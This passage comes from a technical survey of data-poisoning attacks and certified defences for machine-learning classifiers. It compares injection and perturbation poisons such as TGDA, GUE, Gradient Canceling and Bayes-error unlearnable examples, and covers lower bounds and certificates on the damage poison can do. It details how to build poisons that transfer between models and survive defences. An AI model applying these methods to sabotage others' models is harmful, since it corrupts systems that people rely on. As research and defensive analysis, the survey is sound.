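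The strength of a finished poison is also hard to check, because nobody knows how to compute V(A) for a large network. Lu et al. and Liu et al. instead trained new victims and measured their test accuracy.

### How much damage did 3% injected data do?

Lu and colleagues tested injection on CIFAR-10, adding poisoned points numbering 3% of the clean training set. They trained TGDA on 35,000 images and used another 15,000 to estimate the clean loss. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18.

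| Attack | Test accuracy | Drop in points | Hours to make the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.95% | – | – |
| Label flipping | 94.79% | 0.16 | 0 |
| Error-minimising noise | 94.76% | 0.19 | 8.4 |
| MetaPoison | 92.90% | 2.05 | 108 |
| TGDA | 89.41% | 5.54 | 162 |

TGDA's advantage is far larger than the standard deviation over three runs, which was 0.03 points. But MetaPoison was designed for targeted attacks, and Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise was designed to cover the whole training set, so neither was a strong competitor in this setting.

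To make the computation feasible, Lu and colleagues split the data into eight parts and ran TGDA separately on each. Each run therefore optimized its poison against a victim with about an eighth of the data, while the real victim trained on all of it. Even if every run had found the equilibrium of its smaller game, the combined poison would not necessarily have been an equilibrium of the full game.

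Results on handwritten digits are more direct evidence that TGDA did not find the strongest poison. Lu and colleagues built a poison for each of three victims and tested each one on all three. The table gives the drops in accuracy in percentage points.

| Poison built for | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
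| Three-layer network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

The poison built for the convolutional network hurt logistic regression more than the poison built for logistic regression did, so TGDA did not find the most damaging poison for logistic regression. Either TGDA did not reach the best value of its payoff, or cross-entropy on the held-out images ranked the poisons differently from test accuracy.

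An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture would do best here to design the poison for the convolutional network. That poison transferred to both other victims, while the poison designed for logistic regression barely affected the networks.

Lu and colleagues also tried several defences on these victims. Removing the 3% of training points with the highest loss made little difference, perhaps because the altered digits closely resembled clean ones. Sever, which removes points whose gradients are outliers, worked better, reducing the drop from 2.79 to 2.13 points for logistic regression and from 1.11 to 0.98 for the convolutional network.

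Results from small data sets can make injection look more dangerous than it is. When Lu and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 3% and enlarged the training set, two older attacks on a classifier that tells 1s from 7s became less effective.

### How much damage did perturbing every image do?

Liu and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel value in every training image by up to 8/255. They compared GUE with four earlier attacks and trained a new ResNet-18 on each poisoned set.

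| Poison | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.36% | 70.59% |
| Error-minimising noise | 10.16% | 1.90% |
| GUE | 13.25% | 8.35% |
| ShortcutGen | 24.42% | 8.62% |
| Error-maximising noise | 20.28% | 15.40% |
| DeepConfuse | 22.74% | 25.73% |

Feng, Cai and Zhou's attack, DeepConfuse, also approximates the bilevel problem with a generator network. GUE did more damage on both data sets, so its solver may be better, although the two attacks also differ in their payoffs.

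Error-minimising noise beat GUE on both data sets, although the algorithm that generates it does not maximise the victim's loss on clean data. The poison computed as an equilibrium was therefore not the strongest in the comparison.

GUE does work better than the other attacks against a victim who stops training early. Under every other attack, test accuracy peaked near the start of training and then fell, but under GUE it stayed low throughout. A victim with some clean images for validation could save the model at that peak, so final accuracy overstates how well the other attacks work against such a victim.

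The generator can also poison images it was not trained on. Liu and colleagues trained a generator on 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images, then used it to poison the whole set, which reduced test accuracy to about 20%. Someone who keeps publishing new photographs could therefore protect them without solving the game again each time.

GUE transferred well between architectures. Liu and colleagues built it against a ResNet-18, and four other networks trained on the poisoned data reached accuracies between 12.97% and 14.68%. The range for the same four networks was 20.56% to 29.02% with DeepConfuse and 12.32% to 25.09% with ShortcutGen. On VGG16, ShortcutGen led to lower accuracy than GUE did (12.32% against 13.72%). Liu and colleagues did not include error-minimising noise in this test.

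Common data augmentations did little to help the victim. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 11.83% accuracy. Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, gave 14.71%, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, gave 19.84%.

#### Poisons built for adversarial training

Ordinary GUE failed against adversarial training at 4/255, and the victim's accuracy recovered to 76.96%. Liu and colleagues therefore solved a second game in which the simulated victim also trains adversarially. They called the result GUE-AT and compared it with robust error-minimising noise (REM), which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2022. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* describes REM as error-minimising noise made with an adversarially trained network. All the poisons in the table have a radius of 8/255.

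| Poison, and the training radius it was built for | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 2/255 | Adversarial training at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.36% | 92.41% | 89.82% |
| REM, 2/255 | 21.14% | 29.75% | 74.20% |
| GUE-AT, 2/255 | 16.11% | 22.27% | 60.11% |
| REM, 4/255 | 26.15% | 30.90% | 44.91% |
| GUE-AT, 4/255 | 17.86% | 21.19% | 52.79% |

GUE-AT was stronger than REM in most of these comparisons, and by 7 to 10 points when the victim trained at 2/255. But REM did more damage in the hardest case, where the attacker had prepared for a radius of 4/255 and the victim trained at that radius. The victim's accuracy was 44.91% with REM, almost 8 points lower than with GUE-AT. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not converge well for larger adversarial radii, which may explain this result.

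Designing the poison for the victim's exact training method brought little benefit when the victim trained adversarially at radius 2/255. Ordinary GUE, which assumes no adversarial training, left the victim with 22.55% accuracy, and GUE-AT built for that radius left it with 22.27%. GUE-AT built for 4/255 was slightly stronger than both, at 21.19%. Without repeated runs, we cannot tell whether differences of about one point are real.

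### An attack without a simulated victim

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, address the problem that a small share of clean data can undo an unlearnable data set. Their attack tries to make the labels of the poisoned images hard for any classifier to predict, without simulating the victim's training.

The Bayes error of a distribution is the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve on it:

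average over x of [1 − max p(c | x)], with the maximum over classes c.

If two classes are equally likely at some input, for example, even the best classifier is wrong there half the time. The attacker does not know these probabilities, so it estimates them from nearby training examples:

p̂(c | x_i) = [sum of k(x_i, x_j) over the other examples with label c] / [sum of k(x_i, x_j) over all the other examples].

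The similarity k shrinks as the distance between two examples grows. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues measure the distance between their ResNet-18 features. The attack repeatedly moves the images in the direction that raises the estimated Bayes error and clips each shift to at most 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 5.65% to 24.53%.

The table compares a ResNet-18's test accuracy on different mixtures of the CIFAR-10 training images.

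| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All images clean | 95.12% |
| Clean half only | 91.16% |
| Clean half, other half with error-minimising noise | 92.51% |
| Clean half, other half with the Bayes-error poison | 69.68% |
| All images with the Bayes-error poison | 28.12% |

When half of the images were clean, adding images with error-minimising noise helped the victim, while adding images with the new poison lowered its accuracy by more than 21 points compared with training on the clean half alone. But when every image was poisoned, the new attack was weaker. Zhang and colleagues cite a victim accuracy of 20.50% for error-minimising noise, against 28.12% for their own attack. Which poison is stronger therefore depends on how much of the training set the attacker controls. A victim who could recognise the poisoned half would discard it and get back to 91.16% accuracy.

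The attack also transferred to other architectures, where accuracy ranged from 18.14% for VGG-19 to 30.54% for MobileNet v2. Adversarial training raised the victim's accuracy to 74.5%, which Zhang and colleagues report is 21.5 points below ordinary training on clean images. Part of that gap may come from adversarial training itself, which lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.5 points in Liu and colleagues' tests at 4/255.

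#### What the proof covers

The word "provably" in the title refers to the Bayes error of the poisoned data, which limits a model's accuracy on poisoned images but not on clean ones. In the class-mean example, suppose the attacker shifts every positive 0.5 to the left and every negative 0.5 to the right. The positives now run from −0.5 to 1.5 and the negatives from −1.5 to 0.5, so the classes overlap between −0.5 and 0.5 and the Bayes error rises from 0 to 25%. But the class means are now 0.5 and −0.5, so the victim's threshold stays at 0 and its clean accuracy at 100%.

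Shifting every point 0.5 to the left lowers clean accuracy to 87.5% but keeps the classes separate, so the Bayes error stays at 0. An attacker who maximised Bayes error would prefer the harmless poison to this shift. The evidence that the attack lowers clean accuracy on photographs therefore comes from experiments.

The proof that the algorithm never lowers its estimate of the Bayes error also has a gap. It uses a lemma about functions whose gradient changes gradually, but the estimate contains a maximum over classes, which can make its gradient jump. With two classes, an image contributes min(p, 1 − p) to the estimate, where p is the estimated probability of the first class. This function has a sharp peak at p = 0.5, so a step that starts just short of the peak can overshoot it and lower the estimate. In practice, an attacker can work around this by keeping the best poison found so far.

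### Recent defences and targets

Researchers now test unlearnable examples against a wider range of defences. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) compares poisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using different defences and victim architectures. The defences include adversarial training; JPEG compression, which discards fine detail in an image; and UEraser, which trains on strongly augmented images. Besides test accuracy, the benchmark reports an "unlearnable distance" for each poison, where a lower distance means the poisoned data are harder to learn from.

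The same paper argues that error-maximising poisons are not true unlearnable examples, because they steer the model in a wrong direction instead of keeping it from learning. This distinction matters to a data owner who wants the model to learn nothing from the images, but not to an attacker who only wants low test accuracy.

*A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) presents a further defence. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) examines another weakness of unlearnable examples, their vulnerability to pretraining. Most of the attacks above were tested on victims trained from random weights, but many developers start from a pretrained network.

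*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) applies BOME beyond image classifiers, to attack an agent that learns to act inside a world model, a learned simulation of its environment. The attacker alters the simulated dynamics from P to P_ψ, and the agent then learns the policy that earns the most reward under P_ψ. The attacker tries to minimise this policy's reward under the real dynamics P, plus a penalty for making P_ψ differ too much from P. This is again a bilevel problem, with the agent as the follower. If several policies do equally well in the altered simulation, BOME's joint minimisation again favours the one that suits the attacker.

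Some researchers still study much smaller poisoning problems. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) tests its solver on a regression model with 100 training points, where the attacker may change the target values within a total budget. As "optimistic" in the title indicates, it too assumes that the victim breaks ties in the attacker's favour.

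## Can anyone prove that no stronger poison exists?

An attack that lowers a victim's accuracy to 80% proves that this much damage is possible, but a stronger attack may exist. To show that the attack is the strongest, someone must also prove that no allowed poison can lower accuracy further. This was easy in the class-mean example because accuracy had a formula. For larger models, researchers have proved limits on the damage from any allowed poison mostly for convex losses, linear classifiers and specially designed learners.

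### A bound and an attack from the same computation

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies a victim that discards outliers and then minimises a non-negative convex loss, such as hinge loss. The attacker adds q points to n clean ones, and each added point must lie in the feasible set F that the outlier filter accepts. Let r = q/n, and let L(θ) be the average loss of model θ on the clean training data.

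Losses on poisoned points can't be negative, so the victim's clean loss is at most its clean loss plus r times its average loss on the poison. The victim minimises exactly this sum. Its clean loss therefore never exceeds

M = max over poisons in F of min over θ of [L(θ) + r · (average loss of θ on the poison)].

This is the zero-sum objective that made a poor attack on neural networks. Here it serves as an upper limit on the damage.

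M is still hard to compute, because the attacker chooses all q points before the victim responds. If the order of moves is reversed, the attacker sees θ first, which can only help it. Against a fixed θ, its best move is to put every point where the loss of θ is highest. Therefore

M ≤ U(θ) = L(θ) + r · max over (x, y) in F of the loss of θ at (x, y).

Every θ gives a valid bound, and minimising U over θ gives the tightest one. Steinhardt and colleagues do this with an algorithm that runs for q rounds. In each round, the algorithm finds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current model, adds it to the attack, records U, and updates the model to reduce its loss on the clean data and the new point. The lowest recorded U is the bound, and the q collected points are a candidate attack.

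The gap between the bound and the training loss under this attack is at most the algorithm's average regret. Regret is the changing model's total loss over the rounds minus that of the best fixed model. For convex losses, standard methods make the average regret shrink towards zero as q grows, so the gap shrinks towards zero too.

#### A matching attack may still be harmless

Suppose the victim has 1,000 clean points, with the positives all at 1 and the negatives all at −1. The victim scores an input x as wx, with w between −1 and 1, and trains with hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ywx), where the label y is 1 or −1. The attacker can add 30 points anywhere between −5 and 5.

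For w between 0 and 1, the clean loss is 1 − w and the worst poisoned point, a positive example at −5, has a loss of 1 + 5w. So U = 1 − w + 0.03(1 + 5w), which reaches its minimum of 0.18 at w = 1. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so no attack can push the clean training error above 18%.

If the attacker puts all 30 points at −5 with positive labels, the minimum training loss is 0.18, exactly the bound. But the victim still chooses w = 1 and labels every clean point correctly, so all of that loss comes from the poisoned points. The certificate is a tight bound on the damage only when the victim fits the poison well.

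In Steinhardt and colleagues' image experiments, the victim fit the poison almost perfectly, except when there was very little poison. They tested support vector machines with a filter that removes points too far from the centre of their class, either in total distance or along the line between the two centres. In the table, "true" centres are those of the clean data, which a real defender would not know, and "estimated" centres come from the poisoned data. Dogfish is a set of dog and fish photographs, and IMDB a set of film reviews.

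| Data | Class centres | Poisoned points added | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| IMDB | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% |

With the true centres, the certified upper bounds on error at 30% poison were 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish. For text, there was a large gap between the bound and what the attack achieved. Steinhardt and colleagues computed the bound without requiring word counts to be whole numbers, but had to restore that requirement to construct real reviews.

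When the centres are estimated from the data, the attacker can move them and so change which points the filter accepts. The average of two allowed poisons may then not be allowed, so the bound and the attack are no longer guaranteed to match. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image data sets for up to 5% poison.

M applies to test loss only approximately, and only if clean training loss is close to test loss, which regularisation can ensure for linear models, and the filter does not discard clean points that matter. Calculating M also requires the clean data, so a developer can use it to compare defences on known data sets but not to certify a model whose training data may already contain poison.

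### How many points does a chosen bad model cost?

Some attackers first choose a bad model and then look for poison that makes the victim learn it. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, proved a lower limit on the number of points this takes. Leaving out the regularisation terms, the number needed to reach a target θ_t is at least

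(total clean loss of θ_t − total clean loss of θ) / max over (x, y) of (loss of θ − loss of θ_t),

for every other model θ. The numerator is the advantage that θ has on the clean data. The denominator is the most that one poisoned point can do to cancel it. With fewer points, θ still has a lower training loss than the target, so the victim won't choose the target.

In the one-feature example, the model w = −0.2 mislabels every clean point and has a total clean loss of 1,200, while w = 1 has a clean loss of 0. A poison point at −5 labeled positive adds 6 to the loss of w = 1 and nothing to the loss of w = −0.2, so the attacker needs at least 1,200/6 = 200 points to make w = −0.2 fit as well as w = 1. The same comparison gives a minimum of at least 200 points for every other w at or below 0. Every w above 0 is perfectly accurate, so no attack with fewer than 200 points does any damage. For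 an attack with 30 points, the minimax bound shows only that the damage is at most 18%.

Reaching w = −1 takes at least 334 poisoning points, although that model is no less accurate than w = −0.2. The minimum for one target model therefore doesn't establish how many points an attacker needs to do the same damage, because an equally inaccurate model may take fewer points to reach.

Suya and colleagues' 2020 attack repeatedly retrains the victim model and adds the point where the victim's loss most exceeds the target model's loss. For convex losses with suitable regularisation, the victim provably converges to the target. For attacks on support vector machines, the table compares the number of points used with the proved minimum needed to produce the same model.

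| Data (clean training points) | Intended error | Points used | Proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1s and 7s (13,007) | 5% | 1,737 | 874 |
| | 10% | 5,458 | 3,850 |
| | 15% | 6,192 | 4,904 |
| Dogfish (1,800) | 10% | 32 | 15 |
| | 20% | 89 | 45 |
| | 30% | 169 | 83 |

On Adult, a census data set, the attacker wanted the victim to misclassify one cluster of low-income people. The attack came closer to the lower limit there. For one cluster, it used 1,866 points when the limit was 1,667. Suya and colleagues could not compute the limit for logistic regression, because finding the largest loss difference is not a concave problem for that model.

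### Which models can poison reach at all?

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) calls a target model reachable if some poison makes the gradient of the victim's training loss zero there. The clean data's gradient moves the victim away from a bad model, so the poison's gradient has to cancel it.

For logistic regression, let t = y(w·x) be the target's margin on an example, which is positive if the target labels it correctly. If someone scales up the target's weights slightly, the loss on the example changes at the rate −t/(1 + e^t). These rates must add up to zero over the whole training set. On clean data, a bad target usually has a positive average rate, so the poisoned points need negative ones. But no point can have a rate below −0.278, which occurs at t = 1.28. A point with a smaller margin has little weight to pull on,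 and the target already fits a point with a larger margin so well that its gradient is tiny. The share of poisoned points, relative to the clean ones, must therefore be at least

τ = (average of −t/(1 + e^t) over the clean data) / 0.278,

or zero if this is negative. When inputs can take any value and the average rate isn't exactly zero, this condition is also sufficient.

The next table uses the clean points at 1 and −1 again, but with a logistic victim whose weight w can take any value. Every target in the table mislabels all the clean points.

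| Target w | Smallest poison share, any position | Position of the poisoned positives | Smallest share within [−5, 5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 263% | −1.3 | 263% |
| −0.1 | 19% | −12.8 | 28% |
| −0.01 | 1.8% | −128 | 21% |

An attacker who can place points arbitrarily far away can reverse this classifier with any positive share of poisoned points, however small, by aiming for a smaller weight. If the points must stay within [−5, 5], the required share is always above 20%. Lu and colleagues show that when inputs and targets are unrestricted, an attacker with any positive share can make least-squares regression produce any model.

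With c classes and cross-entropy, the constant 0.278 becomes W((c − 1)/e), where W is Lambert's function, the inverse of ze^z. For ten classes the constant is about 1.10, so the threshold is about four times lower. Meeting the threshold is necessary but not sufficient, and the same is true for neural networks. The gradient must be zero in all layers at once, and even then training may not end at that model.

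To test the threshold, Lu and colleagues made bad target models by directly altering a trained network's weights. Their Gradient Canceling attack then adjusted poisoned points to bring the target's gradient as close to zero as possible, and they trained a new victim model on the poisoned data. The table compares the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, with those from their 2022 attack, TGDA. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

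| Victim | Threshold τ | Target model | Canceling, share τ | Canceling, 3% | TGDA, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 115% | 70.87 | 69.66 | 22.97 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 248% | 20.03 | 19.05 | 6.10 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 98% | 24.78 | 23.77 | 9.55 | 1.11 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 129% | 21.69 | 19.98 | 13.73 | 5.54 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 108% | 24.77 | 22.79 | 13.22 | 4.42 |

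At the threshold, the poisoned victims were almost as inaccurate as the targets. But these thresholds use the two-class constant, which Lu and colleagues found more informative in practice. The proved minimum is about a quarter of the threshold for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about an eleventh for TinyImageNet.

A 3% budget is far below every threshold in the table, yet Gradient Canceling still did considerable damage with it. The victim ended up with a model less extreme than the target but still bad. A threshold for one target therefore does not protect a victim whose model class contains many bad models.

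The experiment also shows that TGDA was far from the strongest attack. Part of the difference may come from poisoned pixels outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned digits to the range of the clean data, the drops at 3% shrank to 11.28, 3.25 and 5.87 points for the three MNIST victims, still larger than TGDA's.

### Data that resist every linear attack

How much poisoning raises a linear classifier's error depends heavily on the data. Suya and colleagues (2023) ran four leading attacks on support vector machines with 3% poison and recorded the largest increase in test error. Enron is a set of emails labelled as spam or legitimate, and the filtered version omits the 3% closest to the decision boundary learned from clean data.

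| Data | Clean error | Increase in points | Separation / spread | Separation / feasible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

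Separation, spread and feasible range are all measured along the direction that the clean classifier uses. Separation is the distance between the class means, spread is the standard deviation within classes, and the feasible range is the greatest distance between two allowed poisoned points. The filtered emails are almost perfectly classified when clean but are still the most vulnerable, so low error on clean data does not show that a dataset resists poisoning.

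The theory explains why these quantities matter. For two equally common bell curves of standard deviation σ, with means a distance D apart, an attack that moves the threshold by s without reversing the classifier gives an error rate of

½Φ((−D + 2s)/2σ) + ½Φ((−D − 2s)/2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and s = 0.5, the error rises from 15.9% to 18.8% if D = 2, but only from 2.3% to 3.7% if D = 4, because few points lie near the threshold. A smaller feasible range also limits how far each poisoned point can move the threshold.

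For general data, Suya and colleagues prove that no poison can raise the error above

L(θ_c) + r · ℓ(feasible range),

where θ_c is the clean model and ℓ(m) is the loss on a point that a model gets wrong by m. This is a looser form of Steinhardt and colleagues' bound. In the one-feature example with 30 added points it gives 33%, compared with 18% from U and a true worst case of zero.

The low increases in the table therefore don't prove resistance, because they come from four attacks and the supporting theory is exact only in one dimension. Suya and colleagues also describe the link between the measured quantities and vulnerability as a correlation. In one test of the explanation, they filtered outliers from Enron, which raised the ratio of separation to feasible range from 0.01 to 0.11. This reduced the error under attack only modestly, from 34.8% to 28.8%.

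### What if the victim were the best possible learner?

All these results assume a victim that minimises a particular training loss. Learning theorists usually ask how well any algorithm could do, including one designed to resist poisoning. A limit on how well the best algorithm can do applies to every victim, but a guarantee that the best algorithm does well doesn't protect a developer who uses ordinary training.

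Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let an adversary replace each training example with probability β. They proved that, for nearly any class of concepts, no learner can guarantee an error below e unless

β < e/(1 + e).

Suppose 97% of clean examples are of a common type and 3% are of a rare type. Two concepts in the class agree on the common type but give the rare type opposite labels, and either concept could be the correct one. The adversary can replace each example with probability β, and it always substitutes a rare example with the wrong label. The learner sees correctly labelled rare examples with probability 0.03(1 − β) and wrongly labelled ones with probability β. These probabilities are equal when β = 0.03/1.03, or about 2.9%.

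At that rate, the data look the same whichever concept is true, so more data and more computation don't help. Whatever rule the learner uses, for at least one of the two concepts it mislabels the rare type at least half the time, and its error is 3% whenever it does. Kearns and Li's proof uses the same idea with four points, because their learner requests positive and negative examples separately. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on error in several such models.

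An attacker who injects 3% as many points as there are clean ones produces a contamination rate of 2.9%. A simple argument gives a nearly matching ceiling on the victim's error. Suppose some model in the class labels all clean data correctly, and the victim minimises its *number* of training errors. The correct model can err only on the q poisoned points, so it makes at most q errors. The victim's model makes no more than that, so it mislabels at most q clean training points, or 3% of them. With enough data, its error on new examples is also at most about 3%. Kearns and Li prove a more general result of this kind, in which a learner that nearly minimises its errors on a large sample has an error below e whenever β is below e/4.

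In the one-feature example, adding 1.8% poison far from the clean data could make a logistic victim misclassify every clean point. The same poison would not have affected a victim that minimized the number of errors. Most of the damage comes from the victim's loss function, because the training data still contain enough information to find an accurate model.

Picking the model with the fewest errors is not always the best rule either. Let d be the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way, and let Δ be the distance between the actual noise rate and Kearns and Li's limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that, when Δ is small, this rule needs at least about de/Δ² examples. For some classes, another algorithm needs far fewer.

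#### Attackers who know the test input

In targeted poisoning, the adversary sees the test example before changing up to a fraction η of the training set. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) that if some model in the class is perfect, the best achievable error is proportional to dη. Any learner that withstands this adversary also withstands an indiscriminate one with the same budget, which must use one poison for all test inputs.

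The factor d appears because the attacker can use its whole budget on one input. If d rare inputs have unrelated labels and each makes up a share η of the data, an attacker who knows which of them is the test input can replace all of that input's training examples. This works for any of the d inputs, so the learner is unreliable on a share dη of the test data.

Hanneke and colleagues showed that if no model in the class is perfect, an adversary can force a deterministic learner to have at least twice the error of the best model. That error is close to 1 if the best model is little better than a coin toss. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that randomised learners avoid this. Their best achievable error exceeds that of the best model by about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. The learner picks each model with a probability that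 falls exponentially as its training error rises, the same form of rule that Rahman and colleagues assumed for imperfect followers.

The lower limit comes from predicting a coin toss after seeing earlier tosses, of which the attacker can change 1%. A good learner should almost always predict tails if the chance of heads is 0.4 and heads if it is 0.6. Its probability of predicting heads must rise from near 0 to near 1 between those values. If we divide that interval into ten steps of width 0.02, the probability rises by nearly 0.1 in at least one of them. If the coin's true bias is in the middle of that step, the attacker can move the apparent bias to whichever end makes the wrong prediction more likely. This gives an excess error of the order of √0.01, or 0.1.

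Chornomaz and colleagues also showed that a suitable learner keeps its guarantee even if the adversary sees the learner's random bits in advance, though the adversary still cannot tailor the underlying distribution to those bits.

### Certificates for particular training methods

Other researchers certify particular training procedures. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate network on each, and takes a majority vote. An added point affects only one network, so it can reduce the winner's lead by at most two votes. If the winning class leads the runner-up by 200 votes, 99 added points cannot change the prediction. This guarantee applies to individual predictions, holds whatever the added points are, and works with any type of network.

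The disadvantage is that each network trains on little data. In Lu and colleagues' 2023 tests on MNIST, splitting 42,000 training images among 1,200 convolutional networks left 35 images for each and reduced clean accuracy from 99.13% to 95.53%. For the three-layer network, the vote reduced the damage caused by 0.8% poison from 2.25 points to 1.29, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.39 points.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies ordinary gradient-based training without an ensemble. The attacker knows the data, architecture, starting weights and training settings. At each training step, the method computes ranges that contain all the weights the attacker could have produced. If a prediction is the same for all weights in the final ranges, no allowed poison can change it. The ranges also include combinations of weights that no single poison produces, so they can become too wide to prove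 anything.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes this slack by writing the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Binary variables record which examples the attacker changes and which neurons are active, and quadratic constraints describe the products of weights and inputs. The attacker can change up to a fixed number of examples, either shifting each by a bounded amount or replacing it with any point from a bounded region.

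If a solver finds the global optimum, it yields the strongest poison and a proof that no other allowed poison is stronger. This optimum is the equilibrium of the game in which the follower is a fixed training algorithm. But the result holds for only one set of starting weights and one order of the data. Sosnin and colleagues exactly certified small linear models. For a ResNet-18, the optimization problem would contain about 11 million new weight variables for every training step.

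People who want to make their data unlearnable need the opposite kind of certificate, an upper limit on how accurate a model trained on the poisoned data can be. *UTOPIA* (2026) gives one for tabular data. It bounds the expected accuracy on clean data of a linear classifier with randomly perturbed weights, assuming that the clean and poisoned features are orthogonal, so that training on one does not affect the other. Wang and colleagues' earlier certificate covers networks whose weights are close to those of a model that the data owner trained.

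An unlearnability certificate shows a minimum strength for one poison against a particular set of models. It doesn't rule out a stronger poison, and it doesn't apply if the victim finds an accurate model outside that set.

### Why deep networks remain unsettled

Part of the minimax argument does extend to neural networks. Suppose a ten-class victim trains with cross-entropy, and its hypothesis class contains a network that gives the correct class a probability of at least 0.97 on every clean training image and gives no class less than 0.003 on any allowed image. With 3% injected poison, U for this network is at most

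−log 0.97 + 0.03 · (−log 0.003) = 0.205.

Every exact best response therefore has an average clean training loss of at most 0.205. Each mislabeled image has a loss of at least log 2, so the victim mislabels at most 29.5% of the clean training images, whatever poison is used. A tolerance of η adds at most 1.03η to the loss.

This gives little information about test accuracy, which can differ widely between networks that fit their training images equally well. It also assumes that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. Steinhardt and colleagues warn that with a non-convex loss, an attacker might steer the victim into a bad local minimum, where the bound no longer applies.

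The limits based on VC dimension don't help either. If a network can fit any labelling of its n training images, d is at least n. Changing a single image means η = 1/n, so dη is at least 1 and the guarantee is vacuous. Suya and colleagues discuss the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which avoids VC dimension. Under this conjecture, the number of poisoned points a learner can tolerate is proportional to N/m, where N is the size of the data set and m is the number of clean examples the most efficient learner needs to get the test input right. With N = 50,000 and m = 500, that would be on the order of 100 points. But the conjecture is unproven, and m is usually unknown.

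The remaining uncertainty is much larger for injection than for perturbation. Error-minimising noise on every CIFAR-10 image reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.16%, so no other perturbation could lower it by more than another 10.16 points. With 3% injected points, Gradient Canceling left the same kind of network with 81.2% accuracy, and no theorem discussed here rules out an attack that reduces it much further.
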